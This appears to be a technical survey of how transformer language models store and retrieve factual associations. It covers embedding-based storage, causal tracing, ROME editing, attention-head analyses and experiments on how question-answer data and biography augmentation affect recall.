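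For $N$ answers, Ravfogel and colleagues use codes of length $6\log_2 N$. Random codes of this length can be chosen so that the dot product of any two is at most three quarters of a code's dot product with itself, so the right answer always wins. Stacking $R$ codes and adding one coordinate for the relation gives the embedding dimension in their theorem:

$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1 .$$

The MLP has three layers of weights and a width of order $R \log N$. The version without an MLP uses $R$ attention heads, each of which copies one block and switches on only for its own relation.

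### Where the parameters go

For 10,000 people and 10 relations, the formula gives about 800 dimensions. Doubling the number of people adds only 60, so the MLP hardly grows. This seems to conflict with the counting bound, since twice as many people have twice as many facts.

The embeddings account for the difference. The $N$ subject embeddings have $6R\log_2 N + 1$ numbers each, or about $6NR\log_2 N$ in total, which is 8 million in this example. The 100,000 facts contain about 1.3 million bits if each answer is one of 10,000. Each coordinate of a code is plus or minus one and takes one bit, so the construction uses six times the minimum. Shorter codes would reduce this factor, but the model must still store about $NR\log_2 N$ bits somewhere.

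Geometric storage therefore allows a smaller embedding dimension and a narrower MLP but does not reduce total storage. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the parameter count is similar, but most of the parameters are in a lookup table instead of in computational weights. The lookup table can still make a model faster. To answer a question about Anya, the network reads one row of the table, about 800 numbers, and doesn't need to read the rows for the other 9,999 subjects. A conventional MLP multiplies its input by all its weights, including those that store facts about other people.

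### What trained models do

To see whether gradient descent finds such a solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations. With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall even with 16 relations, for which the formula requires 1,153. With frozen input embeddings, perfect recall with 16 relations required at least 512 dimensions.

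They then fixed the number of relations at 8, varied $N$ from 128 to 32,768 and searched for the smallest dimension $d$ that gave 95% accuracy. With learned embeddings, $d$ grew linearly with $\log N$. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly as $N$ when the MLP had a fixed width of 64, and as $\sqrt N$ when the width was $4d$. Both frozen results are consistent with facts being stored in the weights, because the number of MLP weights is proportional to $d$ at fixed width and to $d^2$ at width $4d$. The experiment supports the logarithm in the formula but doesn't test the factor $R$.

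The codes in trained embeddings need not occupy separate blocks, since they could share coordinates and still be separable. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore fitted one linear map $W_r$ per relation, from a subject's embedding to the vector of its answer, and tested it on held-out subjects. With enough dimensions, the maps recovered the answers almost perfectly. With frozen random embeddings, accuracy was at chance, because the vectors of some subjects contain no information about the answers for others.

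The same maps can be used in reverse to build an embedding as a sum. Join the $R$ maps into one matrix, take its pseudoinverse and call the part that belongs to relation $r$ $B_r$. The shortest vector from which the maps read the desired answers is then

$$s_x = \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{g_r(x)}\, B_r ,$$

where $a_{g_r(x)}$ is the vector of subject $x$'s answer to relation $r$, written as a row. (If no vector meets all the conditions exactly, the formula gives the closest fit.) The stack of codes is the special case in which each $B_r$ writes to its own block.

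To test whether the network uses these answers, they also made the smallest change to a subject's embedding that would replace the subject's answer for one relation, such as changing Anya's work city to Princeton without changing her birth city. In models with enough capacity, the network usually gave the new answer for that relation and kept its old answers for the others. For each configuration, they chose the rank of the maps that gave the best score, so the reported scores are somewhat favourable.

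The transfer test is their strongest evidence. They drew new random facts, froze the trained network and computed new subject embeddings from the formula above. The network answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly. An MLP that had stored the old facts could not have done this. In models trained with frozen embeddings, the same procedure gave accuracy near chance.

By contrast, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* and *MLPs are Hebbians* edit the facts in a small transformer by replacing its whole MLP. So whether the facts move with the MLP or with the embeddings depends on how researchers built or trained the network.

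### The mother of the wife

Some questions require several facts in a row, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of $x$?" The network can find a code for the wife in the embedding of $x$. This code is enough to name her but doesn't identify her mother. That fact is stored in the wife's own embedding, and the network looks up embeddings only for tokens in the text, which doesn't include the wife's name.

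Ravfogel and colleagues describe two ways a model can answer without writing out intermediate steps. The embedding of $x$ can hold the answers to all $R^k$ possible chains of $k$ relations, or $k$ successive layers can each look up a subject-relation pair in an MLP of width about $NR$. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out those steps, avoids both requirements. Once the model has written the wife's name, it can use her embedding to find her mother in one step.

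For 10,000 subjects, 10 relations and chains of three, their constructions have these sizes:

| Method | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chains in the embedding | 3 | 14,008 | 14,000 |
| Pair lookup in each layer | 3 | 26 | 100,000 |
| Written intermediate steps | 1 | 166 | 140 |

They also prove a lower bound for networks that must answer in one pass. If an embedding has $D$ bits and there are at least two steps, the attention and MLP weights together need at least

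$$\max\Big\{(R-1)N\log_2\tfrac{N}{e} - ND,\;\; p\,\big[R^k(\log_2 N - 1) - D\big]\Big\} - RD$$

bits, with $p = \lfloor N/(2R^{2k}) \rfloor$. The first expression says that whatever the embeddings don't store, the weights must. The second uses $p$ subjects whose $k$-step chains never meet, so that the network cannot reuse an answer from one of them for another.

The bound is nearly tight at the extremes but weak in between. In the example above, the first expression sets no minimum for the weights once an embedding has about 106 bits. The second sets none for fewer than two million subjects, because $p$ is zero. So at this size the theorem doesn't rule out a much smaller one-pass solution, and Ravfogel and colleagues leave the middle range open.

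The star-graph models completed several steps without writing them out, but this does not contradict the bound. The bound concerns arbitrary facts, for which the answers at the end of each chain can be unrelated. On a star graph, all nodes of an arm share one piece of information, the arm they belong to, so a single cluster of vectors can replace a long list of answers.

In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, one-layer models with learned embeddings and written steps were almost perfectly accurate, even with four steps and 16 relations. Without written steps, their accuracy fell sharply as steps and relations were added. Models with frozen embeddings failed in nearly every setting, with or without written steps. Because every model had only one layer and both one-pass constructions use one layer per step, the failures without written steps could come from too little depth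 as well as too few dimensions.

### A name is not one token

The tokens in the name Anya Briar Forger also appear in other people's names, so the embedding table has no row specific to her where her answers could be stored together.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small one-layer language model, with one token per word, on sentences about real people, companies, films and other entities. Linear maps from the subjects' input embeddings ranked the right answer first in 71% of cases, and in over 97% when every entity had a single token. The 71% result is not proof that the model stored individual facts in its embeddings, because the words in a name can reveal the answer. For example, a first name often reveals a person's gender or language.

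Facts also have to share the embeddings' limited space with other information that many parts of the network use. With a million entities and 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives room for 34 relations if the embeddings store nothing else. Trained models fit more facts into the same space than the formula predicts, but the embedding table is small. With 100,000 tokens of 4,096 dimensions each, it has about 410 million parameters, or 6% of a 7-billion-parameter model. If such a model stores two bits of knowledge per parameter, as Allen-Zhu and Li estimated, most of its facts must be outside the table.

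Ravfogel and colleagues reply that the structure may arise in middle layers. Early layers could combine the tokens of a name and build a vector that contains the person's answers, from which later layers select one. Their probes of pretrained models fit this, since answers were easier to read from later layers than from input embeddings. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, also consider the two accounts compatible, since early and middle layers could look up the subject's attributes and the geometric account would describe the result.

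This reply answers the objection about names but gives up much of the original claim. If early layers turn "Anya Briar Forger" into a vector that contains Menlo Park, their weights have to store where she works, so the saving in MLP width applies only to the later layers. The remaining claim is that the lookup uses the subject alone as its key and returns many answers at once, whereas the pair lookup uses the subject and relation together and returns one.

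### Observations that separate the accounts

In small models, the two accounts predict different results for the same tests:

| Test | Facts in the weights | Facts in the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Add subjects, keep the relations | Required dimension grows as a power of $N$ | Required dimension grows as $\log N$ |
| Fit linear maps on some subjects' embeddings | Fail on other subjects | Read other subjects' answers |
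| Encode new facts in the embeddings, freeze the MLP | Near chance | Many new facts answered correctly |
| Install an MLP made for other facts | Answers change to the other facts | No source for the other facts |

The mistakes of models that are too small provide another test. If the codes in an embedding have to share too few dimensions, the selector should return a mixture of the subject's answers. Ravfogel and colleagues found this with 16 relations. At 48 dimensions, a model with learned embeddings was right 59% of the time, and 84% of its errors were answers that were correct for a different relation of the same subject. The share was 39% in a frozen model with 55% accuracy, and random errors would give 0.37%. Because the frozen model also makes this kind of error often, a single such mistake is weak evidence of how a model stores facts.

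When the small models trained by Ravfogel and colleagues made these errors, they mostly got the subject right and the relation wrong, as if answering "euro" when asked for the capital of France. The researchers compare this to a language model confusing one capital with another, but the comparison fits poorly because a model that names the wrong capital has the relation right and the subject wrong. The relation-only stage of training better explains that kind of error.

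A prompt that names the subject before the relation, such as "France has as its capital", can be used to test whether the later layers of a pretrained model select the answer from a vector that holds several answers or look it up from the subject and relation as a pair. They select it if the hidden state at "France" already contains Paris, and replacing that part with Rome makes the model answer "Rome" without changing its answers about France's language or currency. With a pair lookup, the hidden state at "France" would contain nothing about Paris to replace. Finding where the answer was stored would also require changing the weights of the early MLPs and checking whether the content at "France" changes.

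## Evidence on recall inside pretrained language models

Pretrained models are harder to test than small models trained on invented facts, because researchers don't choose the facts or wording in the training text. Since 2020, researchers have examined trained models by inspecting single neurons, disturbing hidden states and rewriting weights.

### What single neurons respond to

Any MLP can be written in key-value form, so the form is not evidence that a trained MLP works as a memory. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what the keys match and which words the values promote. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they collected the 25 passages that activated it most strongly, and graduate students looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of those passages.

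The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the passages often shared little more than their last word. One neuron in layer 5 responded to passages ending in "press", whether they were about journalists or pushing a button. In the upper layers, the passages more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

Geva and colleagues scored each neuron's value (its output vector) against the output embeddings. They then checked whether the top-scoring token was the word that came next in the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. This almost never happened in the first ten layers, but in the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, nearly 9,000 times the chance rate. Hundreds of neurons were typically active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron.

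The experiment supports the view that MLPs act as key-value memories in general, but a passage ending in "press" is a cue to wording, not a fact about a subject. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) revisits this view by comparing MLPs with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split hidden states into interpretable features, but a neuron can be easy to interpret without storing a fact.

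### Restoring one hidden state

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested facts directly. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and save every hidden state.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject.
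3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one of the saved hidden states.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carried information that the answer depends on.

Across 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the lost percentage points. Restoring states just before the prediction also had a large effect, as expected, but the effect at the subject in the middle layers was a new finding.

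Restoring the outputs of a run of ten MLPs at the subject's last token recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues also restored hidden states while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. Early states then lost their effect, whereas states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention at its noisy values didn't cause this loss. So the middle MLPs have to process the subject's name before it helps the model find the answer.

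Some prompts do not follow the average pattern. In a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and in one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" did not matter.

### Inserting one pair into a matrix

Meng and colleagues suggested that a middle-layer MLP takes the subject as its key and returns properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They tested this by writing false facts into a single MLP, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's second matrix, $W = W_{\text{out}}$, as a linear associative memory. The key is the whole vector of neuron activations, $k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, so a fact doesn't need its own neuron.

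Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in the memory and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old pairs as closely as possible and maps the new key $k_*$ exactly to the new value $v_*$:

$$\min_{\hat W}\; \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_* .$$

Suppose that the old matrix is the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, so that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. With a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, the new matrix satisfies $\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C = KK^\top$ gives

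$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*},$$

where the constraint determines $\Lambda$. The edit is thus a single outer product, like one term of the simplest associative memory. It adds the difference between the desired output and the present one, so the old value disappears. The factor $C^{-1}$ limits the interference. For any other key $k$, the output moves by the correction $v_* - Wk_*$ times

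$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

In two dimensions, suppose $k_* = (1,1)$ and $C$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so most stored keys point along the first axis. The edit then moves the output for the key $(1,0)$ by 1% of the correction, compared with 50% without $C^{-1}$. It moves the output for $(0,1)$ by 99% of the correction, but few stored keys point that way. The keys stored in a real model are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from the activations on a sample of Wikipedia text.

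The key $k_*$ is the average activation at the subject's last token when the subject follows each of 50 short random texts. The value $v_*$ is an MLP output, found by gradient descent, that makes the model predict the new answer. The search penalizes changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". The key therefore represents only the subject, while the value contains the relation and the answer.

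Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts from their CounterFact dataset into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The first two columns of results give the percentage of tests in which the false answer was more probable than the true one. The last column gives the percentage in which the true answer was still more probable for similar subjects, whose facts should stay the same.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
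|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Dai and colleagues' knowledge-neuron method uses gradients to select neurons that seem responsible for a fact, then changes their output vectors. It barely altered the answers here. Either the selected neurons did not hold the facts, or the method changed those neurons in the wrong way.

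ROME edits affect some related text. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. But the edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same fact stated starting from Seattle need separate edits. A linear memory is also one-directional, because its matrix maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ but does not map $v_*$ back to $k_*$. Storing the answer in the subject's embedding would have the same limitation, so the failure doesn't favour either account. Other implied facts may also stay unchanged. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the optimization doesn't require its country to become France.

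### Edits that work in the wrong layer

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best there. On average, this seemed to hold in GPT-2 XL, where edits carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to the peak of the MLP effect in tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. Editing methods usually change layers 4 to 9 of this model, but tracing placed many of these facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

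The edits worked anyway. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

A ceiling effect may partly explain why tracing results did not predict editing success. ROME achieved on average 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Success therefore varied little. However, Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship with other models, editing methods and measures of success. They also designed an edit that resembles tracing because it requires the model to produce the true answer from a noisy subject. Tracing results were related to the success of this edit, but explained only a small part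 of the variance.

Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as a reasonable way to study where information is during a run. Tracing can locate information correctly and still be a poor guide to editing. An edit adds a vector optimized to produce a new answer, and it can work wherever later layers read that vector, even if the old fact came from somewhere else. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several matrices of the Mamba architecture and starts from the observation that any linear transformation can act as an associative memory. A successful edit therefore shows that a matrix can store a new association, but not that training stored the old one there.

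An inserted fact may also look different from a learned one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of ROME's changes to identify edited layers.

### From the subject to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced information through the whole network instead of looking for a single location. For each of two models, GPT-J and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly. They describe recall in three steps.

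The first step, subject enrichment, was measured by scoring the hidden state at the subject's last token against the vocabulary and taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When the average of the subject's input embeddings was scored instead, the share was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Switching off ten early MLPs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 reduced the upper-layer share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

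The last position in the prompt receives information about the relation before information about the subject. Geva and colleagues found this by blocking attention from the last position to other positions in a few consecutive layers. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but this effect peaked in later layers.

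In the final step, attention extracts the answer. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector whose top token was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. When attention extracted the answer, that answer ranked on average only about 1,000th in the subject's hidden state, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked token.

Some attention heads also seem to store facts themselves. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2, a head's weights, applied to one of the subject's tokens, placed the answer among the ten highest-scoring tokens. This fits the finding by Nichani and colleagues that small transformers can divide facts between attention and MLPs. Whether large models do the same remains open. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, presents storage in MLPs and storage in attention as two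 hypotheses. It also describes work by Yao and colleagues, who removed connections between components and found circuits that involve both attention and MLPs.

One weakness in the evidence for enrichment is that a hidden state can contain many words associated with a subject without containing the answers to particular questions about it. For example, a hidden state for Iron Man could contain "armor" but not his creator or his first film.

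Rohweder and colleagues measured this more specifically in OLMo-3-7B, a newer model. They estimated how changes in a subject's hidden state affect the model's output after "is known for", and used this to read answers from the state without specifying a relation. The true answer was among the top five tokens for 71% of cities' countries, 36% of athletes' sports, 2% of companies' headquarters and 1% of people's mothers. The model may not have learned who many of these mothers are, and the method may miss facts that a different readout would find. Still, enrichment seems to make some kinds of fact much more prominent than others.

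### Votes of unequal strength

The three-step account describes one main route to the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found several routes whose contributions add up, mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8b. It splits each attention head's contribution to a token's score by the position it came from. A head counts as a subject head for a relation if the subject contributes, on average, more than ten times as much to the right answer's score as the relation does. In a relation head, the relation contributes more than ten times as much as the subject, and mixed heads lie in between.

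Subject heads extract a certain kind of attribute regardless of the question. Given a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, one subject head still raises the score of "basketball". On such prompts, relation heads raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the strongest relation heads with outputs from other prompts, performance did not fall on average. Some MLPs also promote many answers of the right type.

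This resembles vote counting, in which the right answer wins because it is on both the subject's list and the relation's list. The votes are less equal in Pythia, where some subject heads strongly favour the right answer over the subject's other attributes. These heads also read a hidden state that earlier MLPs have enriched, whereas the heads in the vote-counting construction read a raw token vector.

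Mixed heads differ more from the construction. Their contribution from the relation's position often favours the right answer too, because information about the subject has already reached that position. Combining subject and relation information this way could distinguish Anya Briar Forger's birth city from her work city, which independent contributions from the subject and relation cannot always do. *Summing Up the Facts* did not test this on pairs of relations with shared answers, and its dataset is small and handwritten. It also counted a prompt as correct if the answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens, so its results better describe how the right answer becomes a strong candidate than how it becomes the top prediction.

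### A true sentence that changes the answer

If a model recalls facts by adding up cues, an irrelevant cue should be able to disturb recall. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) showed this with sentences that leave the fact unchanged. GPT-2 normally places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but it answered "Chicago" after the true statement that the tower is not in Chicago. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters made the same mistake after eight repetitions of the statement.

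Jiang and colleagues tested the effect on the 21,919 prompts of CounterFact by adding an instruction not to think of the wrong answer. The wrong answer then outscored the right one more often, and repeating the instruction strengthened the effect. Copying a word from the prompt doesn't fully explain this, because mentioning "France" could also push a model towards the wrong answer "French". The experiments covered only open models from 2024 or earlier, and the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions already handled the word "not" somewhat better.

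To model such errors, Jiang and colleagues invented a task called latent concept association. Each token stands for a string of $m$ bits, which represent hidden concepts. The network sees tokens that tend to resemble a target token, possibly mixed with random ones, and has to name the target. Their construction uses a single attention layer that averages the prompt, orthogonal embeddings $e_t$ and the value matrix

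$$W_V = \sum_t e_t \Big(\sum_{t' \in N_1(t)} e_{t'}\Big)^\top ,$$

where $N_1(t)$ contains the tokens that differ from $t$ in exactly one bit. The score of $t$ is then the share of prompt tokens that are one bit away from it.

Suppose a prompt contains the three-bit tokens 001, 010 and 100. All three are one bit away from 000, so 000 gets three matches. No other token gets more than two, and the network answers 000. If 001, 010 and two copies of 111 are added to the prompt, 011 has six matches and 000 has five. The answer changes to 011, even though it never appears in the prompt. The word "France" can favour "French" in a similar way.

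Trained one-layer models learned a value matrix similar to the constructed one. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the trained value matrices with the constructed ones, accuracy did not fall significantly. But when the embedding had fewer dimensions than there were tokens, the models also needed trained embeddings, and training gave more similar vectors to tokens with more bits in common. In that case, the solution relied on both a lookup matrix and the geometry of the embeddings.

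The task leaves out word order, so adding "not" to the prompt could not reverse its meaning. The targets also follow from similarity, whereas nothing about Anya Briar Forger's name implies that she was born in Princeton. The model therefore explains how cues can mislead retrieval better than how a network stores arbitrary facts.

### Lookup in early layers, selection in later ones

The best evidence for lookup in the weights is the role of the early and middle MLPs. Geva and colleagues could read few of a subject's attributes from its name's input embeddings, but many from the hidden state after these MLPs. The main objection is that they read both with the output embeddings, which may work poorly for early layers. Ravfogel and colleagues used linear maps to read many answers directly from a small language model's input embeddings. The MLPs could in principle be translating information already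 there, but a large model's embedding table is too small to hold most of its facts.

Later layers fit the geometric account at least as well. If a hidden state already contains several attributes before the model reads the relation, attention only has to select one of them, and subject heads that respond to the wrong question are imperfect selectors. ROME's success also fits this account, because writing "Paris" into the output of an MLP at "Space Needle" puts it into the vector from which later layers select. The edit uses the subject alone as its key, so a model can return a new answer without looking up a subject-relation pair, although it may use such a lookup for other facts.

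The standard CounterFact scores measure whether an edit changes the model's answers to the same question about similar subjects. They don't measure whether it also changes answers to other questions about the edited subject, such as the Space Needle's architect or height, though testing this would help to settle the matter.

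## Experiments on question-answer data and recall

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how question-answer (QA) data affects recall by training models on biographies of 100,000 invented people and on questions and answers about half of them. They then tested the models on the other half, whose facts had appeared in training only as statements in the biographies. They asked six questions about each person, one for each attribute, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and counted only exact matches as correct.

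The experiments used two versions of the biographies. One fills in sentence templates, with about 50 available for each attribute. For the other, Meta's language model Llama wrote a short biography from each person's attributes, which gave less regular text.

### Questions at the start or at the end

In mixed training, biographies and questions appear together from the first step. With one biography per person, the models answered 86.6% of the test questions correctly on the template biographies and 77.7% on the model-written ones.

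In two-stage training, the model learned the biographies before it was trained on any questions. After the first stage, it predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. Fine-tuning on questions about half of the people could bring accuracy on those questions close to 100%, but accuracy on questions about the other half was only 9.7% for the template biographies. Most of this came from the birth date, which had 33% accuracy and comes right after the name in the biographies. The other five attributes must have averaged about 5%, although always answering "New York" would score 13.7% on the work city.

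More capacity and more repetition did not help. A model with 682 million parameters, nearly 7,000 per person, still failed after training on every biography 1,350 times. Forgetting was not the main problem either. When Allen-Zhu and Li also fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small low-rank additions to them, accuracy rose only slightly.

### Studying to pass the test

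Allen-Zhu and Li tracked accuracy during mixed training and found that it rose in this order:

1. on questions about the people whose questions were in the training data;
2. on the biographies of those same people;
3. on the biographies of everyone else, after a delay;
4. on questions about everyone else.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to students who "study to pass the test", working through old exam papers and looking up the answers in the textbook. To answer the questions, the model must link each answer to a name, which makes the same people's biographies easier to predict. They suggest that the model gradually learns to link the remaining biographies to names in the same way, and can then answer questions about those people too.

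Questions made up 80% of the training text in this experiment, which may have encouraged this order. A larger share of questions raised accuracy on the test half, especially when the biographies had little variety. Ordinary pretraining data contains far fewer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li note that only 2% of the original Llama's training tokens came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

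### Rewriting the biographies

Two-stage training can also work if the statements change. Allen-Zhu and Li call this knowledge augmentation: the pretraining text restates the same facts in several wordings or orders. For the template biographies, accuracy on the test half after QA fine-tuning was as follows:

| Biographies in pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
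| One per person, one random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Adding French translations raised accuracy to about 40%, and replacing "she" with the full name in every sentence also helped.

The best two-stage result is ten points above mixed training on single biographies, although the model saw no questions during pretraining. Early QA data can therefore lead to recall but is not necessary for it. Augmentation made little difference to mixed training, which already worked well without it.

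Repeated shuffling probably helps because it keeps the model from relying on earlier facts to predict later ones. Shuffling once doesn't prevent this, because each person still has only one text, with the facts in a fixed order. A single shuffle also means the birth date no longer always follows the name, which may be why recall fell from 9.7% to 4.4%. Linear probes of the pretrained models fit this explanation, since more augmentation made more attributes readable at the name.

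The work city was the hardest attribute to recall. It is determined by the employer (everyone at Meta Platforms works in Menlo Park, for example), so a model can link the city to the company instead of the person.

Rewriting some people's biographies can improve a model's recall of facts about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, the "celebrities", with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. They fine-tuned the model on questions about this group alone and tested it on the original people, who still had one biography each. Recall for the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies made up only a sixth of the pretraining text. With model-written biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, and the gain was smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format.

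Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model that reads in both directions avoids problems of sentence order. They used a variant of BERT, an architecture that learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. The model recalled birth dates and university subjects well but struggled with the other attributes, even in mixed training. A hidden word is often easiest to predict from its neighbour, as "WA" is from "Bellevue", so the model has little need to link a birth city to the person's name.

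### Repetition, wording and practice

Adding questions to the training data changes several things at once. Some facts appear more often and in more varied wording. The model also trains on the question form used in the test and on producing answers.

The number of times each person appears in training cannot explain the results of Allen-Zhu and Li. Their runs on template biographies lasted 80,000 steps, or about 540 passes through a set with one biography per person. With five biographies per person, the same number of steps makes about 108 passes, so each person still appears about 540 times. In mixed training, biographies are only a fifth of the text, and a person with no questions in the training data appears about 108 times. Yet recall for these people was about nine times as high as in two-stage training with one biography per person.

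In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) aimed to separate the effect of practice at answering from that of the facts themselves. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 1,000 invented country-capital pairs. One copy saw the pairs only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B". The other saw them in five forms, including a question and the short entry "Capital of A: B". Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new pairs, written only as statements.

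Both copies completed the new statements, with 99.5% and 99.7% accuracy. On the prompt "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the statement-only copy scored 0.0% and the copy with practice in five forms scored 97.7%. The statement-only copy still scored zero when trained four times as long on the new facts.

Practice worked even when the facts were false or weren't about capitals. Accuracy on this prompt was 63.9% after practice with wrong capitals and 90.0% after practice with currencies. Rewording the statements was much less effective. At an exposure level of 5%, accuracy was 0.3% with reworded statements and 38.1% with the other prompt forms.

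But this kind of practice transfers only to similar prompts. The list prompt "- Capital of X:" shares its first words and its colon with one of the practised forms. The practised copy reached only 16.5% accuracy on "X's capital is", which shares no two adjacent tokens with any practised form. The words just before the answer mattered most. In a related run with five relations, ending the list prompt in "is" instead of a colon raised the statement-only model's accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%.

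Jang and colleagues also replaced the hidden state just before the answer with the one the model produces for a statement. This raised accuracy on the list prompt from 0.0% to 96.3%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. The weights therefore contained the capitals, but the list prompt did not produce a hidden state that could retrieve them.

This failure has a different cause from the one in Anya's case. In "The capital of X is Y", the name X is the only clue to Y, so the statement-only copy had linked the capital to the right name but could not retrieve it from the new prompt. Allen-Zhu and Li's two-stage model was fine-tuned on questions about 50,000 people, but it had linked Anya's employer to the details that preceded it in her biography instead of to her name. Recall requires both the right link and a question in a form the model can use. Rewording and shuffling the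 biographies creates the link, and QA fine-tuning trains the model on the form of the question. Mixed training can do both at once, which is probably why it depends so little on augmentation.

### From invented people to real documents

Before these controlled experiments, researchers had found a similar gap with real documents. In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) trained BART, an early language model, on Wikipedia passages. After training on 547 passages, it could restore 66% of the answers when they were masked in the text. After QA fine-tuning, it still could not correctly answer most questions about passages it had memorized.

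They also showed that overlap between training and test questions can inflate accuracy. BART gave 609 correct answers on WebQuestions, a widely used question set, and 604 of them had appeared as answers in the training data.

In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested pre-instruction-tuning, which trains a model on questions before training it on new articles. They used Llama 2, whose pretraining data largely predates the events of 2023, and Wikipedia articles about that year. The test questions were about 256 film articles. The models were trained on these articles, but the training questions were only about other articles.

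| Training | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Articles, then questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Articles and questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Pre-instruction-tuning | 45.4% | 62.7% |

The best variant for the smaller model reached 48.1% by training on questions alone, then on questions with their source articles, and finally on the new articles. Training on questions without their source articles gave the smaller model only 28.6%, slightly less than the usual order, and the larger model 49.7%, slightly more. With real articles, practice at answering seems to help most when the training also shows how an article expresses the answer.

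Wikipedia's prose makes that connection harder to learn than a template would. In the article on *Oppenheimer*, the sentence containing "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" doesn't name the film. The model has to infer from context which film Lame edited, just as it has to connect "She" to Anya in a biography.

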